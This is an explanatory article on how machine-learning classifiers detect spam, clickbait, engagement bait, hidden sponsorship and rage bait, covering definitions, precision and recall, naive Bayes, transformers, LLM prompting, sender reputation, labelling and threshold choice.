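# Machine-learning classifiers for spam, clickbait and rage bait: how they work and where they fail

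## What the classifiers look for and how their errors are counted

A machine-learning classifier is a program that scores how well an item, such as an email, headline, post or video, fits a category. Some classifiers learn the category from examples people have labelled, while others follow written instructions. Email services have long used classifiers to catch spam. Social platforms now also use them to detect advertising that hides its sponsor and several kinds of "bait", meaning posts designed mainly to attract clicks, reactions or anger. When an item's score passes a threshold the service has chosen, the service acts on it, for instance by moving an email to the spam folder or showing a post to fewer people.

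Facebook identified clickbait with a method that many email spam filters already used. According to Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016), in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, staff sorted tens of thousands of headlines into clickbait and the rest, and a program then looked for phrases common in the clickbait but missing from the other headlines. Silverman and Huang (2017), in *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*, announced a model to detect posts that beg for likes and shares, for which Facebook's teams had reviewed hundreds of thousands of posts. The term "rage bait" entered the general vocabulary later. Oxford University Press shortlisted it for Word of the Year 2025, citing a threefold rise in its use over one year (*Oxford Word of the Year 2025 press kit*, 2025).

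### Five categories and what decides them

Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes blocklists of spam senders, counts an email as spam only if it is both unsolicited and bulk, whatever it is about. Unsolicited means that the recipient never gave verifiable permission, and bulk means that the sender sent substantively the same text to many people. A job enquiry to a stranger is normal because it isn't bulk, and a newsletter is normal because its subscribers asked for it. If a garden-furniture shop buys 200,000 addresses and sends them all the same spring offer, that is spam, but the identical email to customers who signed up for offers is not.

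Wording alone therefore can't show whether an email is spam, so mail providers often use complaints as a stand-in for consent. An older post on CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, gives the working definition of many large internet providers as "mail our users complain about". This definition spares providers arguments with senders over permission, but it also turns a lawful newsletter into spam once enough readers forget they subscribed and complain. Consent hardly applies on a social feed, where nobody gives permission post by post, so the rule there depends on purpose. Meta's *Spam* policy, which covers Facebook and the company's other platforms, prohibits material designed to deceive, mislead or overwhelm users in order to inflate viewership. Error rates for spam in email and on Facebook therefore measure different things.

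Sponsored content is a post made in return for payment or goods, and it is undisclosed when the audience is not told. A hiker's post saying "Day nine in these boots and not one blister" is undisclosed advertising if the maker sent the boots free on condition of a post, but it is just an opinion if the hiker bought them. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, draws the same line in its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), using dog food as an example. An owner who buys a bag and praises it online has not made an endorsement in the legal sense, but one who praises it after joining a scheme that hands out free products for review has. Praise for a free bag is not an endorsement if the owner got it through a store coupon and nobody asked for a review.

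The FTC (2025) requires endorsers to disclose not only cash payments but also free or discounted products, early access and the chance to win a prize, when a significant minority of the audience would not understand or expect the connection. A film star in a television commercial for food does not have to disclose the fee, because viewers assume it. A tennis player who praises an eye clinic on social media does have to disclose the connection if the clinic paid for the endorsement or provided free surgery. The notice must also be hard to miss, so one that appears only after a click on "more" does not qualify. A classifier can check whether a post includes a notice, but it cannot directly detect a payment made outside the post.

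Clickbait is a headline, title or thumbnail that draws clicks by withholding or misstating what the content delivers. An example is "This town just banned cars, and the reason will stun you" above an article about one street that closes on Saturdays for a market. People who study clickbait disagree about which gaps between promise and content count. In 2016, Facebook's reviewers checked whether a headline withheld information that a reader needed to understand the article, and whether it exaggerated in a misleading way. Meta's *Clickbait Links* guideline still covers both, and adds surface signs such as capital letters and rows of exclamation marks.

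*Te Ahorré Un Click* (Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto, 2025), a study of headlines in Spanish-language news, defines clickbait as headlines that deliberately leave something out to arouse curiosity. By this definition, a headline that teases the day's dollar price is clickbait even though the article gives the price, but a lurid headline that tells the whole story, such as one about a crocodile that ate two sharks, is not. If the invented headline were shortened to "Town bans cars", Facebook's second test would catch it because it misleads, but this definition would not, because the headline opens no curiosity gap.

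Even the narrower rule depends on what readers knew when the headline appeared. Mordecki and colleagues discuss a June 2020 headline about an unnamed golfer who tested positive for coronavirus at a tournament. They label it legitimate because it was the first such case, so the case itself was the news. They label a November headline with nearly the same wording, about an unnamed Real Madrid player who tested positive before a match, as clickbait because by then readers wanted to know which player. Their formal definition also includes the word "deliberately", which they had to drop when labelling because a labeller cannot see an author's intent.

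Engagement bait is a post that asks for likes, replies, shares or follows in order to gain reach or payment, such as "Tag three friends who owe you a pizza." It is the easiest of the five to recognise because the request is in the text, but honest requests can use the same words. "Please share" may appear under a photograph of a missing child. Meta's *Engagement Bait* guideline therefore exempts requests that serve a specific call to action, such as finding a missing person, raising money or sharing a petition, along with posts that invite people to show whether they support an issue. Applying these exemptions requires judging a post's purpose. X (formerly Twitter) relies partly on repetition instead. In July 2026, its head of product, Nikita Bier, set the limit at three requests of the type "I'll follow everyone who replies", according to Social Media Today.

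Oxford University Press defines rage bait as online content "deliberately designed to elicit anger or outrage" by annoying, goading or insulting people, usually to increase traffic to or engagement with a page or account. For instance, a man might film himself scrubbing a steak with dish soap and say that people who skip this step are filthy. The video is rage bait if he made it to draw angry comments, but not if he believes what he says, even though the two versions could look identical.

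Harsh language is a poor guide to whether a post is rage bait. *From Detection to Characterization* (Qi, Ito and colleagues, 2026), a study of Japanese posts on X, gives as an example of rage bait a remark, containing no insult, that people who call themselves neither right-wing nor left-wing are almost always right-wing. A post complaining that a politician's punishment was far too lenient is more openly angry, but the study's labellers marked it as ordinary. They had to consider whether the author seemed to want to provoke, whether the post angered them personally, and whether it would anger others. In an interview for Stanford's *Why we can’t stop clicking on rage bait*, the communication scholar Angèle Christin recommends looking instead at who published the post, what else that person shares, and what they stand to gain.

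These categories differ in how much a program can detect from the text alone. Most of what defines engagement bait is visible in the post. Identifying clickbait requires the headline, the article and some idea of what the audience already knew. Spam and hidden sponsorship depend on facts outside the text, but those facts usually leave a trace, such as a subscription record, a contract or a bank transfer, so an investigator with the right access could check a label. Rage bait leaves no equivalent record. Labeling it means making an informed guess about what the poster intended and how angry readers will be, which varies from reader to reader.

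### Counting the errors

Suppose a platform runs an engagement-bait classifier on 1,000 posts, and careful reviewers have established that 50 are bait. The figures are invented.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement bait | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Legitimate posts | 38 (false positives) | 912 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

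Every decision falls into one of the four inner cells. A true positive is bait that the classifier caught, and a false negative is bait that it missed. A false positive is a legitimate post that it flagged, and a true negative is a legitimate post that it let through.

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 posts, 50 of which are bait, and flags 78 posts, 40 of which are bait. Recall is the share of bait that the classifier flags, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are bait, here 40 of 78, or 51 percent. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate posts that the classifier flags, here 38 of 950, or 4 percent. The base rate is the share of all posts that are bait, here 5 percent. Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.63 in this example.

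The same 38 mistakes give a false positive rate of 4 percent and a precision of 51 percent. For somebody who posts only legitimate material, the false positive rate is the chance that the system will flag any one of their posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were flagged correctly, so a reviewer will find that almost half of the flagged posts should not be there. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 95.2 percent, only slightly above the 95.0 percent that a program would score if it never flagged anything.

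Precision also depends on the base rate. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be 95 percent on a test set that was half bait. Researchers build such sets because random samples contain too few examples of rare categories. Qi and colleagues report a precision of 82.65 percent and a recall of 86.20 percent on 2,000 posts, half of them rage bait. Only 4.11 percent of their random sample was labeled rage bait, so the reported precision does not predict precision on a live feed.

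All of these measures take the 50 as given, and somebody had to decide on the 50. Where people disagree about a category, researchers report how far two labellers agree beyond chance, usually as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the table showed the work of two people, one of whom marked 50 posts as bait and the other 78, they would agree on 952 posts, or 95.2 percent. But two people who marked posts at random at those rates would both choose "bait" 0.4 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.078) and both choose "legitimate" 87.6 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.922), so they would agree 88 percent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.952 − 0.880) / (1 − 0.880), or 0.60.

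For real rage bait, kappa is about the same, though raw agreement is much lower. The two crowdworkers who checked 200 posts for Qi and colleagues agreed on 78.5 percent of them. The sample was balanced, so chance alone would give about 50 percent agreement, and kappa comes to 0.57. The study's training labels came from GPT-5.4 mini, a large language model (a model trained on very large amounts of text, which can classify from written instructions). Each crowdworker agreed with that model on about 75 percent of the posts, for a kappa of 0.50. The finished classifier matched the model's labels 84 percent of the time, more often than the two people matched each other, but this accuracy measures how well it reproduces the language model's judgments.

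A tighter rule can raise agreement. Mordecki and colleagues reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers) of 0.825 on clickbait, compared with 0.36 to 0.73 for earlier datasets. However, two of their three labellers had written the rule, and all three discussed their disagreements on a first batch of 100 items. The result is good evidence that trained people can apply the definition consistently, but not that ordinary readers mean the same thing by "clickbait". Because readers may differ, the best-known English corpus instead showed labellers several definitions, collected many graded judgments per headline and let each person decide what counted as clickbait.

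### What happens to a flagged item

An email service can block a message or deliver it to the spam folder, where the recipient can still find it. It can also block all mail from a sender. Spamhaus, for example, lists senders of unsolicited bulk mail, and mail servers that use the list can refuse messages from those senders. A social platform can remove a post or leave it up with a label, such as a notice of paid partnership. That notice suits undisclosed advertising because the missing disclosure is the only problem.

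Facebook's main response to bait is demotion, which means showing an item to fewer people without removing it. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (2025) explains that the size of the reduction depends on, among other things, the poster's past violations and the system's confidence in its prediction. Silverman and Huang also announced stricter reductions for Pages that repeatedly used engagement bait. In July 2025, according to Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* (2025), the company stopped demoting fourteen categories of content, including one for Pages that its systems predicted to be spam, but not clickbait links or engagement bait.

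Finally, a platform can stop paying creators. X's *Original Content Rewards Program* (2026), which replaced the company's revenue-sharing scheme in September 2026, pays creators for views by paying subscribers. Creators who repeatedly ask for likes, replies or follows can be suspended from the programme or permanently removed, though they can appeal. Withholding payment is also an obvious way to discourage rage bait, since Christin finds it especially common among creators whose income comes mainly from platform payouts. However, the programme's list of grounds for losing payment includes copied posts and misleading content but not rage bait.

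## How a message, image or video becomes a score

A classifier can score an item only after software has turned it into numbers. The oldest spam filters count individual words. Newer classifiers use neural networks that convert a whole sentence, picture or video into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Email services also add facts from outside the message, such as who sent it and how many people have complained about that sender.

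### Naive Bayes

Naive Bayes treats each word in a message as separate evidence for or against spam. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues applied the method to junk email in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998). The programmer Paul Graham made it popular with a simple version described in *A Plan for Spam* (2002), and the free filter SpamAssassin (2024) still includes a classifier that follows his essay.

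The calculation starts with the prior odds, which are the odds that a message is spam before any of its words count. It then multiplies them by one likelihood ratio per word. The ratio expresses how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail:

odds of spam = prior odds × P(word 1 | spam) / P(word 1 | legitimate) × P(word 2 | spam) / P(word 2 | legitimate) × …

P(word 1 | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain word 1. Suppose an email reads "Claim your prize by Thursday", and "claim" occurs in 10 percent of spam and 1 percent of legitimate mail, a ratio of 10:1. Suppose also that the ratio is 20:1 for "prize" and 1:8 for "Thursday", which people mostly use when arranging to meet. The other two words are equally common in spam and legitimate mail, so they don't change the result. If half of all incoming mail is spam, the prior odds are 1:1, and the odds that this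 email is spam are 1 × 10 × 20 × 1/8, or 25:1, which is a probability of 25/26, or about 0.96.

If only one message in ten were spam, the prior odds would be 1:9 and the same words would give a spam probability of 0.74. Graham left out the prior because the share of spam in his mail changed from hour to hour. This is equivalent to assuming prior odds of 1:1.

The method is "naive" because it assumes, wrongly, that words occur independently of one another within spam and within legitimate mail. If "wire" and "transfer" each have a ratio of 20:1 but always appear together, the pair is only worth 20:1 as evidence, but the formula multiplies the two ratios and gets 400:1. Scores therefore tend to cluster near 0 and 1. For this reason, Sahami and colleagues did not believe that the probabilities were accurate, but they found that a threshold of 0.999 worked. They set it that high because losing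 a real email is much worse for the user than seeing a junk one. The email about the prize reaches the inbox with their threshold but goes to the spam folder with Graham's threshold of 0.9.

Graham estimated his ratios from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. He counted each occurrence in legitimate mail twice to reduce false positives. He scored each message using only the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5. One dubious business proposal scored 0.9027, barely over the threshold. "Madam", which never occurred in his legitimate mail, counted 99:1 towards spam, while "shortest" counted about 20:1 the other way. Without "madam", the remaining fourteen words give a spam probability of about 0.09.

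The ratios also depended on whose mail the filter was trained on. Graham designed Arc, a dialect of the programming language Lisp, and received a lot of mail about Lisp, so that word worked almost like a password for reaching him. A filter trained on somebody else's mail would have treated it as neutral.

A word can also mean different things in different places. In Graham's mail, "offers" had a spam probability of 0.96, whether it came from "special offers" or "this approach offers". He expected that counting pairs of words would give "special offers" a probability of 0.99 and "approach offers" 0.1 or less. But with the same amount of mail, a larger vocabulary leaves fewer examples of each term, as if the collection had shrunk. Graham (2003) noted this in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, after he had started to count "free" in a subject line separately from "free" in the body.

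### Fine-tuned transformers

A transformer is a neural network that takes context into account without a separate count for every phrase. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known transformer for classifying text, and RoBERTa is a later variant.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token gets an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it (768 numbers in the smaller standard version of BERT). In each layer, the network recalculates every token's numbers as a weighted mixture that draws on all the other tokens in the text. After the last layer, "held" has different numbers in "your parcel is held" than in "your parcel is not held". BERT also places a special marker at the start of the text, and the marker's final embedding serves as a summary of the whole text.

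A final classifying layer turns that summary into a score. It multiplies each number h in the summary by a weight w, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here z is the natural logarithm of the odds. Naive Bayes computes a sum of the same form, because multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms. For the email about the prize, ln 10 + ln 20 − ln 8 is 3.22, and the second formula turns 3.22 into 0.96. Naive Bayes adds fixed values for single words, while a transformer adds learned features of the whole text.

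The network learns its weights in two stages. In pre-training, developers hide words in a very large body of ordinary text and adjust the network until it predicts them well. In fine-tuning, they add a new classifying layer and continue training on examples with labels such as "clickbait" and "not clickbait". Whenever the score for an example is wrong, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made it less wrong. This adjusts the earlier layers as well as the new one, so a few thousand labelled examples can be enough to adapt what the network learned in pre-training.

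Fine-tuning also works on the large language models (LLMs) that generate text, but they have so many weights that training them all takes a lot of computing power. To reduce this, *SpaLLM-Guard* (Salman and Basta, 2025), a study of spam in text messages, used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices.

The choice of network makes only a modest difference, and the better choice depends on the task. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuned BERT-type and text-generating models on ten datasets. On hyperpartisan articles, meaning heavily one-sided news, the best BERT-type model reached an F1 score of 0.865, compared with 0.820 for the best text-generating model. On fake news, the text-generating models were ahead, by 0.907 to 0.854.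 The paper suggests that BERT-type models are better at picking up wording and tone, while text-generating models have more knowledge of the world. It did not test rage bait, but if that explanation is right, rage bait should resemble hyperpartisan news more than fake news.

### Adding hand-made features

Developers can also use a neural network only to produce the embedding and have a simpler program compute the score. Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues (2026) did this for clickbait headlines in *Click It or Leave It*. They obtained a 1,000-number embedding of each headline from a commercial OpenAI model and added 15 hand-designed "informativeness measures", including the share of capital letters, the share of very common words, the number of superlatives and a readability index. XGBoost, a program that builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it,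 then turned the combined list into a score.

They also combined several measures into a single "baitness" score, the average of four parts that cover eye-catching typography, curiosity, sentiment and ease of reading. The curiosity part is

curiosity = √((second-person pronouns + 2 × superlatives + speculative words + bait words) / 4)

with the fraction capped at 1. In "This town just banned cars, and the reason will stun you", the only cue is "you", so curiosity comes to √(1/4), or 0.5. Three more such words would take it to the maximum. A headline announcing only that an unnamed footballer has tested positive for coronavirus contains no cue at all and scores zero, although Mordecki and colleagues would call it clickbait because it withholds the name. The measures are easy to explain to a user for the same reason that they miss such cases, since each one is a count of something on the surface.

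The hand-made features still seem to help. XGBoost reached an F1 score of 0.864 with embeddings alone, a similar tree-based program reached 0.821 with the 15 features alone, and the combination reached 0.909. The comparison is imperfect because the embeddings-only version used 3,072 numbers per headline, while the combined version used 1,000. But *ClickGuard* (Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues, 2026) reports that shortening the embeddings barely changed performance, so the features are the more likely source of the gain.

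*ClickGuard* describes a browser extension that shows readers this score. It puts coloured badges next to links in search results and, once the reader opens an article, displays the probability of clickbait as a percentage. That percentage is based on prior odds of 1:1, because the researchers trained the classifier on 20,000 clickbait headlines and 20,000 others. Suppose the extension shows 80 percent, or odds of 4:1, and that this is accurate for a balanced collection. On a news site where one headline in ten is clickbait, the same evidence gives odds of 4:9, or 31 percent.

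### Prompting a large language model

An LLM can classify items without any training on the task. The user writes a prompt that names and defines the categories and specifies the answer format, and a program inserts the item to be classified. The prompt in *Click It or Leave It* contains a one-sentence definition of clickbait and instructions to judge only the title and answer with a single digit, 0 or 1.

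If the model replies with only a digit, the service gets a decision but no score, so it has no threshold to adjust. The service can ask the model for a probability, as the open-source mail filter Rspamd does, but Rspamd's documentation warns that forcing the reply into a strict data format often makes the estimate worse. If the model's supplier allows it, the service can instead use the probability the model assigns to "1" as the next token. Neither figure is a measured frequency, so a service that wants 0.9 to mean that nine in ten such messages are spam has to check that against labelled mail.

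Prompts differ mostly in how much help they give the model. A zero-shot prompt contains no examples, while a few-shot prompt contains several with their correct labels. Examples do not always improve accuracy. Salman and Basta tested models that are now old, including GPT-4, and found that adding ten randomly chosen spam messages to the prompt lowered GPT-4's accuracy on text messages from 92.75 to 87.40 percent. Ten examples chosen to resemble the messages the model had got wrong raised it to 96.35 percent. However, they kept swapping examples until accuracy on a set of 400 messages stopped rising, so part of that gain probably comes from tuning the examples to that set.

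Maggini and colleagues found the same instability with smaller models. Llama 3.1's F1 score on hyperpartisan articles fell from 0.751 with one example per category to 0.587 with ten. Choosing examples that were as different from one another as possible sometimes made results steadier but did not reliably improve them.

A system can choose different examples for each item by retrieving labelled ones that resemble it. It stores an embedding of each labelled example, computes the embedding of the new item, and puts the closest matches into the prompt. For a post reading "Tag three friends who owe you a pizza", it might retrieve an earlier "Tag someone who owes you a beer" with the label "engagement bait". Moderators can then teach the system to recognise a new tactic by adding one labelled post, with no retraining. But a wrong label does more damage with this method, because the system retrieves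 it when a similar post arrives.

A prompt can use a long written rule instead of examples. Among the prompting methods that Maggini and colleagues compared, the most effective was generally a codebook, which sets out a definition, the signs to look for and how to treat borderline cases. With a codebook, Llama 3.1 scored 0.810 on hyperpartisan articles, close to the 0.820 it scored after fine-tuning. But codebooks made results worse for political bias, and across all the tasks fine-tuning usually did better than prompting. The models had roughly 7 to 12 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading LLMs, so the size of fine-tuning's lead may be different for current models.

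Michaluk and colleagues compared most of these approaches on one set of headlines, half of them clickbait:

| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, prompt without examples | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompt with a few examples | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompt with a few examples | 0.84 |
| RoBERTa-type model that somebody else had fine-tuned for clickbait | 0.84 |
| XGBoost on embeddings | 0.86 |
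| XGBoost on embeddings and hand-made features | 0.91 |

The two XGBoost classifiers had an advantage because they had trained on headlines from the same collections as the test and could learn how clickbait was labelled in them. The prompted models had only a definition and, in the few-shot runs, a handful of examples. The table is therefore evidence for training a classifier when a service has plenty of labels made under its own rule, but it is weaker evidence about which method best recognises clickbait from new sources.

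Prompts are attractive mainly because anyone can change them. The *LLM classifier* documentation for the mail server Stalwart invites administrators to rewrite the prompt to fit local needs, but says the gain in accuracy over a statistical classifier has to justify the cost.

### Images, sound and video

A multimodal classifier takes more than one kind of input and needs an encoder for each, which is a network that converts the input into an embedding. An image encoder usually cuts a picture into small squares and processes them much as a text transformer processes tokens. For a video, software typically samples some frames, transcribes the speech and extracts any on-screen text.

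The system then combines, or fuses, the results. In early fusion, it joins the embeddings and trains one classifier on the combined list. *Click It or Leave It* uses a small-scale form of early fusion, appending 15 measures to a headline's embedding. In late fusion, separate classifiers score the title, picture and speech, and the system merges the scores with a simple rule such as an average or a maximum.

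Late fusion is easier to build and still works when an input is missing, but it works less well when the deception lies in the combination of inputs. A video might have the title "I didn't think I'd be saying goodbye", a thumbnail of a hospital bed and ten minutes of footage in which the presenter gives away an old sofa. The title, thumbnail and footage are each harmless on their own, so separate classifiers might score them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for an average of 0.2. A classifier with early fusion could learn that this combination is suspicious if its training data included enough similar cases.

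A more direct approach tests whether the inputs contradict each other. Some models, trained on pictures and their captions, place the embeddings of images and text in a shared space, where a picture of a dog lies close to the word "dog". A program can measure how close the thumbnail is to the transcript, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Michaluk and colleagues include a text-only version among their measures, the similarity between an article's title and its body.

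Similarity is a crude test of whether an image is misleading, though. A photograph of the author above an article on tax has little in common with the text but doesn't mislead readers, while a thumbnail of a shark in a swimming pool is very similar to a video explaining that there was never a shark in the pool. To catch the second case, a system has to work out what the thumbnail leads viewers to expect and check whether the video matches. For instance, a multimodal LLM can describe that expectation in words and compare it with the transcript. Each extra step can introduce errors, and running a large model on every video takes far more computation than comparing two lists of numbers.

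### Signals from outside the content

Sahami and colleagues found in 1998 that facts about a message could help more than its wording. Besides single words, they gave their filter about 35 suspicious phrases, such as "FREE!", and about 20 other features, such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu, whether the message came through a mailing list and what time it arrived. In a test on 251 messages, the filter that used only words wrongly flagged five legitimate ones. Adding the phrases corrected one of these errors, and adding the other features corrected the remaining four. The test was small and the cues are dated, but modern filters still use this kind of evidence. Google's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* lists signals that include characteristics of the sender's IP address (the number that identifies the sending server), the domain, whether a bulk sender has authenticated its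 mail, and feedback from users.

Authentication comes first because anyone can type any address into an email's "From" line, so a filter can't rely on a sender's reputation until it has checked the address. Google's *Email sender guidelines* use three standards. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the owner's server adds a cryptographic signature to every message. DMARC requires the domain that passes one of these checks to match the one in the "From" line, and tells receiving servers what to do with messages that fail. Since February 2024, anyone who sends mail to personal Gmail accounts has needed SPF or DKIM, and anyone who sends them more than 5,000 messages a day has needed all three. Passing proves only which domain sent a message. A spammer can pass with his own domain, but any complaints then count against that domain.

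Much of a sender's reputation comes from user reports. Google tells senders to keep the share of their mail that recipients report as spam below 0.10 percent and never to let it reach 0.30 percent. A high rate makes Gmail more likely to classify the sender's later messages as spam. Social platforms use an account's history in a similar way. Meta, for example, considers past violations when it demotes a post.

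Blocklists of known bad links and domains can catch messages with too little text for word counts to expose. Graham predicted that filters would drive spammers to send a neutral sentence followed by a web address. In early 2003 he received such a message, from someone who claimed to have just finished a homepage, and the link led to an advertisement for a pornographic site. Spammers can evade a blocklist by registering a new address.

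Services rely on these signals partly because they are harder for spammers to manipulate than text. A spammer can rewrite a message in seconds, now with help from LLMs, but can't easily give a new domain a long record of sending mail that people wanted. The signals also help indicate whether recipients consented to an email, which determines whether it is spam and can't be judged from the text. Checking them takes little computation. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, for example, Gmail temporarily slows mail from a server whose IP address lacks a matching entry in the internet's directory of names, a check that doesn't require analyzing the message.

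Reputation scoring can penalise legitimate senders who share an IP address with spammers. Small organisations often send mail through shared addresses, and Google warns that any user's behaviour affects the reputation of everyone on the address. Graham argued in 2003 that a text classifier mostly loses mail that sounds like spam, which people tend not to miss, whereas a blocklist loses mail from people who "chose the wrong ISP" (internet provider). A legitimate sender can reword a message that a text classifier has flagged, but rewording won't repair a reputation that other users of the address have damaged.

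A working filter combines this evidence. In Rspamd, each check that fires adds a named marker with a weight, and the message's score is the sum of the weights. An experimental module instead trains a small neural network on the pattern of markers. The LLM is optional and runs late in the process. By default, Rspamd skips it if the naive Bayes component has already classified the message as spam with high confidence, if the score already points to legitimate mail, or if the text has fewer than ten words. If an administrator uses several LLMs, Rspamd adds a spam marker only if most of them give a spam probability above 0.75, and a legitimate marker only if most give one below 0.25. Otherwise it records the result as uncertain and relies on the other checks.

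### Where the labels come from

All of these methods need labelled items, though a prompt without examples needs them only for testing. The easiest labels to collect come from users. Graham proposed giving everyone two delete buttons, one of them for spam, so that each person's filter would learn their own definition of it. Gmail's classifiers learn from user reports on a far larger scale. *Stop Clickbait* (Chakraborty, Paranjape and colleagues, 2016) presents a browser extension that let readers correct its decisions, with a classifier retrained every day on the corrections.

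User reports arrive constantly and reflect new spam tactics, but people also report messages that merely annoy them. Reports also depend on what the filter has already done. Users can report only the spam that reaches them, and they recover legitimate mail only if they look in the spam folder. Graham pointed out that people stop checking that folder when the filter gets better. The remaining false positives then go uncorrected, and the next round of training can treat them as confirmed spam.

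Paying crowdworkers to label a sample avoids that bias but introduces another. For the Clickbait Challenge 2017, a public competition, organisers collected 38,830 Twitter posts from 27 US news outlets and had five crowdworkers grade each on a four-point scale from 0 to 1. Michaluk and colleagues converted the grades to yes-or-no labels, counting a post as clickbait if its median grade was at least 0.5. Under that rule, a post graded 0, 0, 0.66, 0.66 and 0.66 gets the same label as one graded 1 by all five people. The classifier then trains on both labels as equally certain, although two of the five people saw no clickbait in the first post.

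A third shortcut is to label items by source, counting everything from a notorious site as clickbait and everything from a news agency as legitimate. This quickly produces thousands of labels, but a classifier can score well on them by learning each publisher's style. If a clickbait site runs many lists, the classifier learns to treat numerals as evidence of clickbait, which raises the clickbait score of an agency's headline about "12 injured". One of the collections in *Click It or Leave It* has 32,000 headlines from outlets such as BuzzFeed, Upworthy and ViralNova, and nobody documented how they were collected. If the outlets determined the labels, the F1 score of 0.91 partly measures how well the classifier recognises publishers.

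The labeller is increasingly another model, as it was for the rage bait that Qi and colleagues studied. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (2024) describes an LLM that reviews user-reported spam, which is used to train other models, and handles 1,000 times more of it each day than Gmail could before. Rspamd has an option, off by default, that feeds an LLM's verdicts to its naive Bayes classifier as training labels. Rspamd uses the LLM mainly on messages that its other checks could not settle, so these labels are for the hardest cases, where the LLM is most likely to be wrong.

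## What theory says about thresholds, rare content and adversaries

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) states that the general principle for choosing a threshold is to make the decision with the lowest expected cost.

### Where to put the threshold

Suppose that letting a bad item through costs 1, that losing a wanted item costs L, and that a particular item is bad with probability q. Flagging it is a mistake only if it is legitimate, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − q) × L. Passing it is a mistake only if it is bad, so the expected cost of passing is q. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

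q / (1 − q) > L

The left side is the odds that the item is bad, so the service should flag it only when those odds exceed L. As a probability, the threshold is L / (1 + L). Graham's threshold of 0.9 corresponds to L = 9, and Sahami and colleagues' threshold of 0.999 corresponds to L = 999.

The right L depends on what the service does with flagged items. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (2000), Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues thought 999 reasonable for a filter that deletes messages, since most people would find it unacceptable to lose a real email. They thought 9 reasonable for a filter that returns the message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, since resending is only slightly more trouble than deleting a spam message by hand. Similarly, on a social platform, a legitimate poster loses part of the audience if a post is demoted and all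 of it if the post is removed. A platform might reasonably set L at 3 for demotion and 50 for removal, for example, and would then demote a post with 4:1 odds of being engagement bait but not remove it.

An L of 999 is very demanding. Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested their filter on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Having no filter gives a penalty of 481, one point for each spam message that arrives. One version of the filter caught 74 percent of the spam and blocked only two legitimate messages, but its penalty was 2 × 999 plus 126 for the spam it missed, or 2,124. The only versions that beat having no filter used 300 words as evidence and trained on all the available mail. They caught about 63 percent of the spam and blocked no legitimate mail. The researchers concluded that the filter was not safe enough for a system that deletes what it flags.

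The rule also assumes that the odds are accurate. If L is 100, a naive Bayes filter that double-counts the evidence from "wire" and "transfer" computes odds of 400:1 instead of 20:1 and blocks a message it should have passed.

Even a plain statement such as "ten times as bad" needs care. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, give a more general rule that also counts the benefit of correct decisions:

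threshold odds = (value of passing a legitimate item − value of flagging it) / (value of flagging a bad item − value of passing it)

In one of their examples, a correct decision is worth 1, a missed spam message −1 and a blocked legitimate message −10. The threshold is then (1 + 10) / (1 + 1), or 5.5, rather than 10. L therefore has to be based on the difference in value between a right and a wrong decision for each kind of message.

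No formula can supply L. The values in these studies are the researchers' judgments of how much harm losing an email does, which varies hugely between a shop's newsletter and a job offer. L also depends on whose losses the service counts. If a platform wrongly demotes a post, most of the loss falls on the person who wrote it. A platform that counts only its own losses will therefore choose a lower L, and suppress more legitimate posts, than the people who write them would want.

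### Why rare content produces so many false positives

Let p be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Bad items that the classifier flags make up a share p × r of all items, and legitimate items that it flags make up (1 − p) × f. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The detector for Japanese rage bait that Qi and colleagues published in 2026 shows how much p matters. They do not report a false positive rate, but their test results imply one. The test set had 1,000 rage-bait posts and 1,000 others. Recall was 86.20 percent, so the detector flagged 862 of the rage-bait posts. Precision was 82.65 percent, so it flagged about 1,043 posts in total, of which about 181 were legitimate. The false positive rate was therefore about 18 percent.

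In the random sample, 4.11 percent of posts were rage bait. At that rate, 100,000 posts would include 4,110 rage bait posts, and the detector would catch 3,543 of them. It would also flag 18 percent of the 95,890 legitimate posts, or about 17,360. Precision would be about 17 percent, so about five out of six flagged posts would be legitimate.

The detector must have had a much lower false positive rate in use. When Qi and colleagues ran it on 17.4 million posts, it flagged 6.42 percent of them, whereas a false positive rate of 18 percent would have flagged about 18 percent even if none were rage bait. If recall and the base rate stayed the same, 3.54 percent of all posts were flagged correctly and 2.88 percent were flagged wrongly, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 percent and a precision of about 55 percent.

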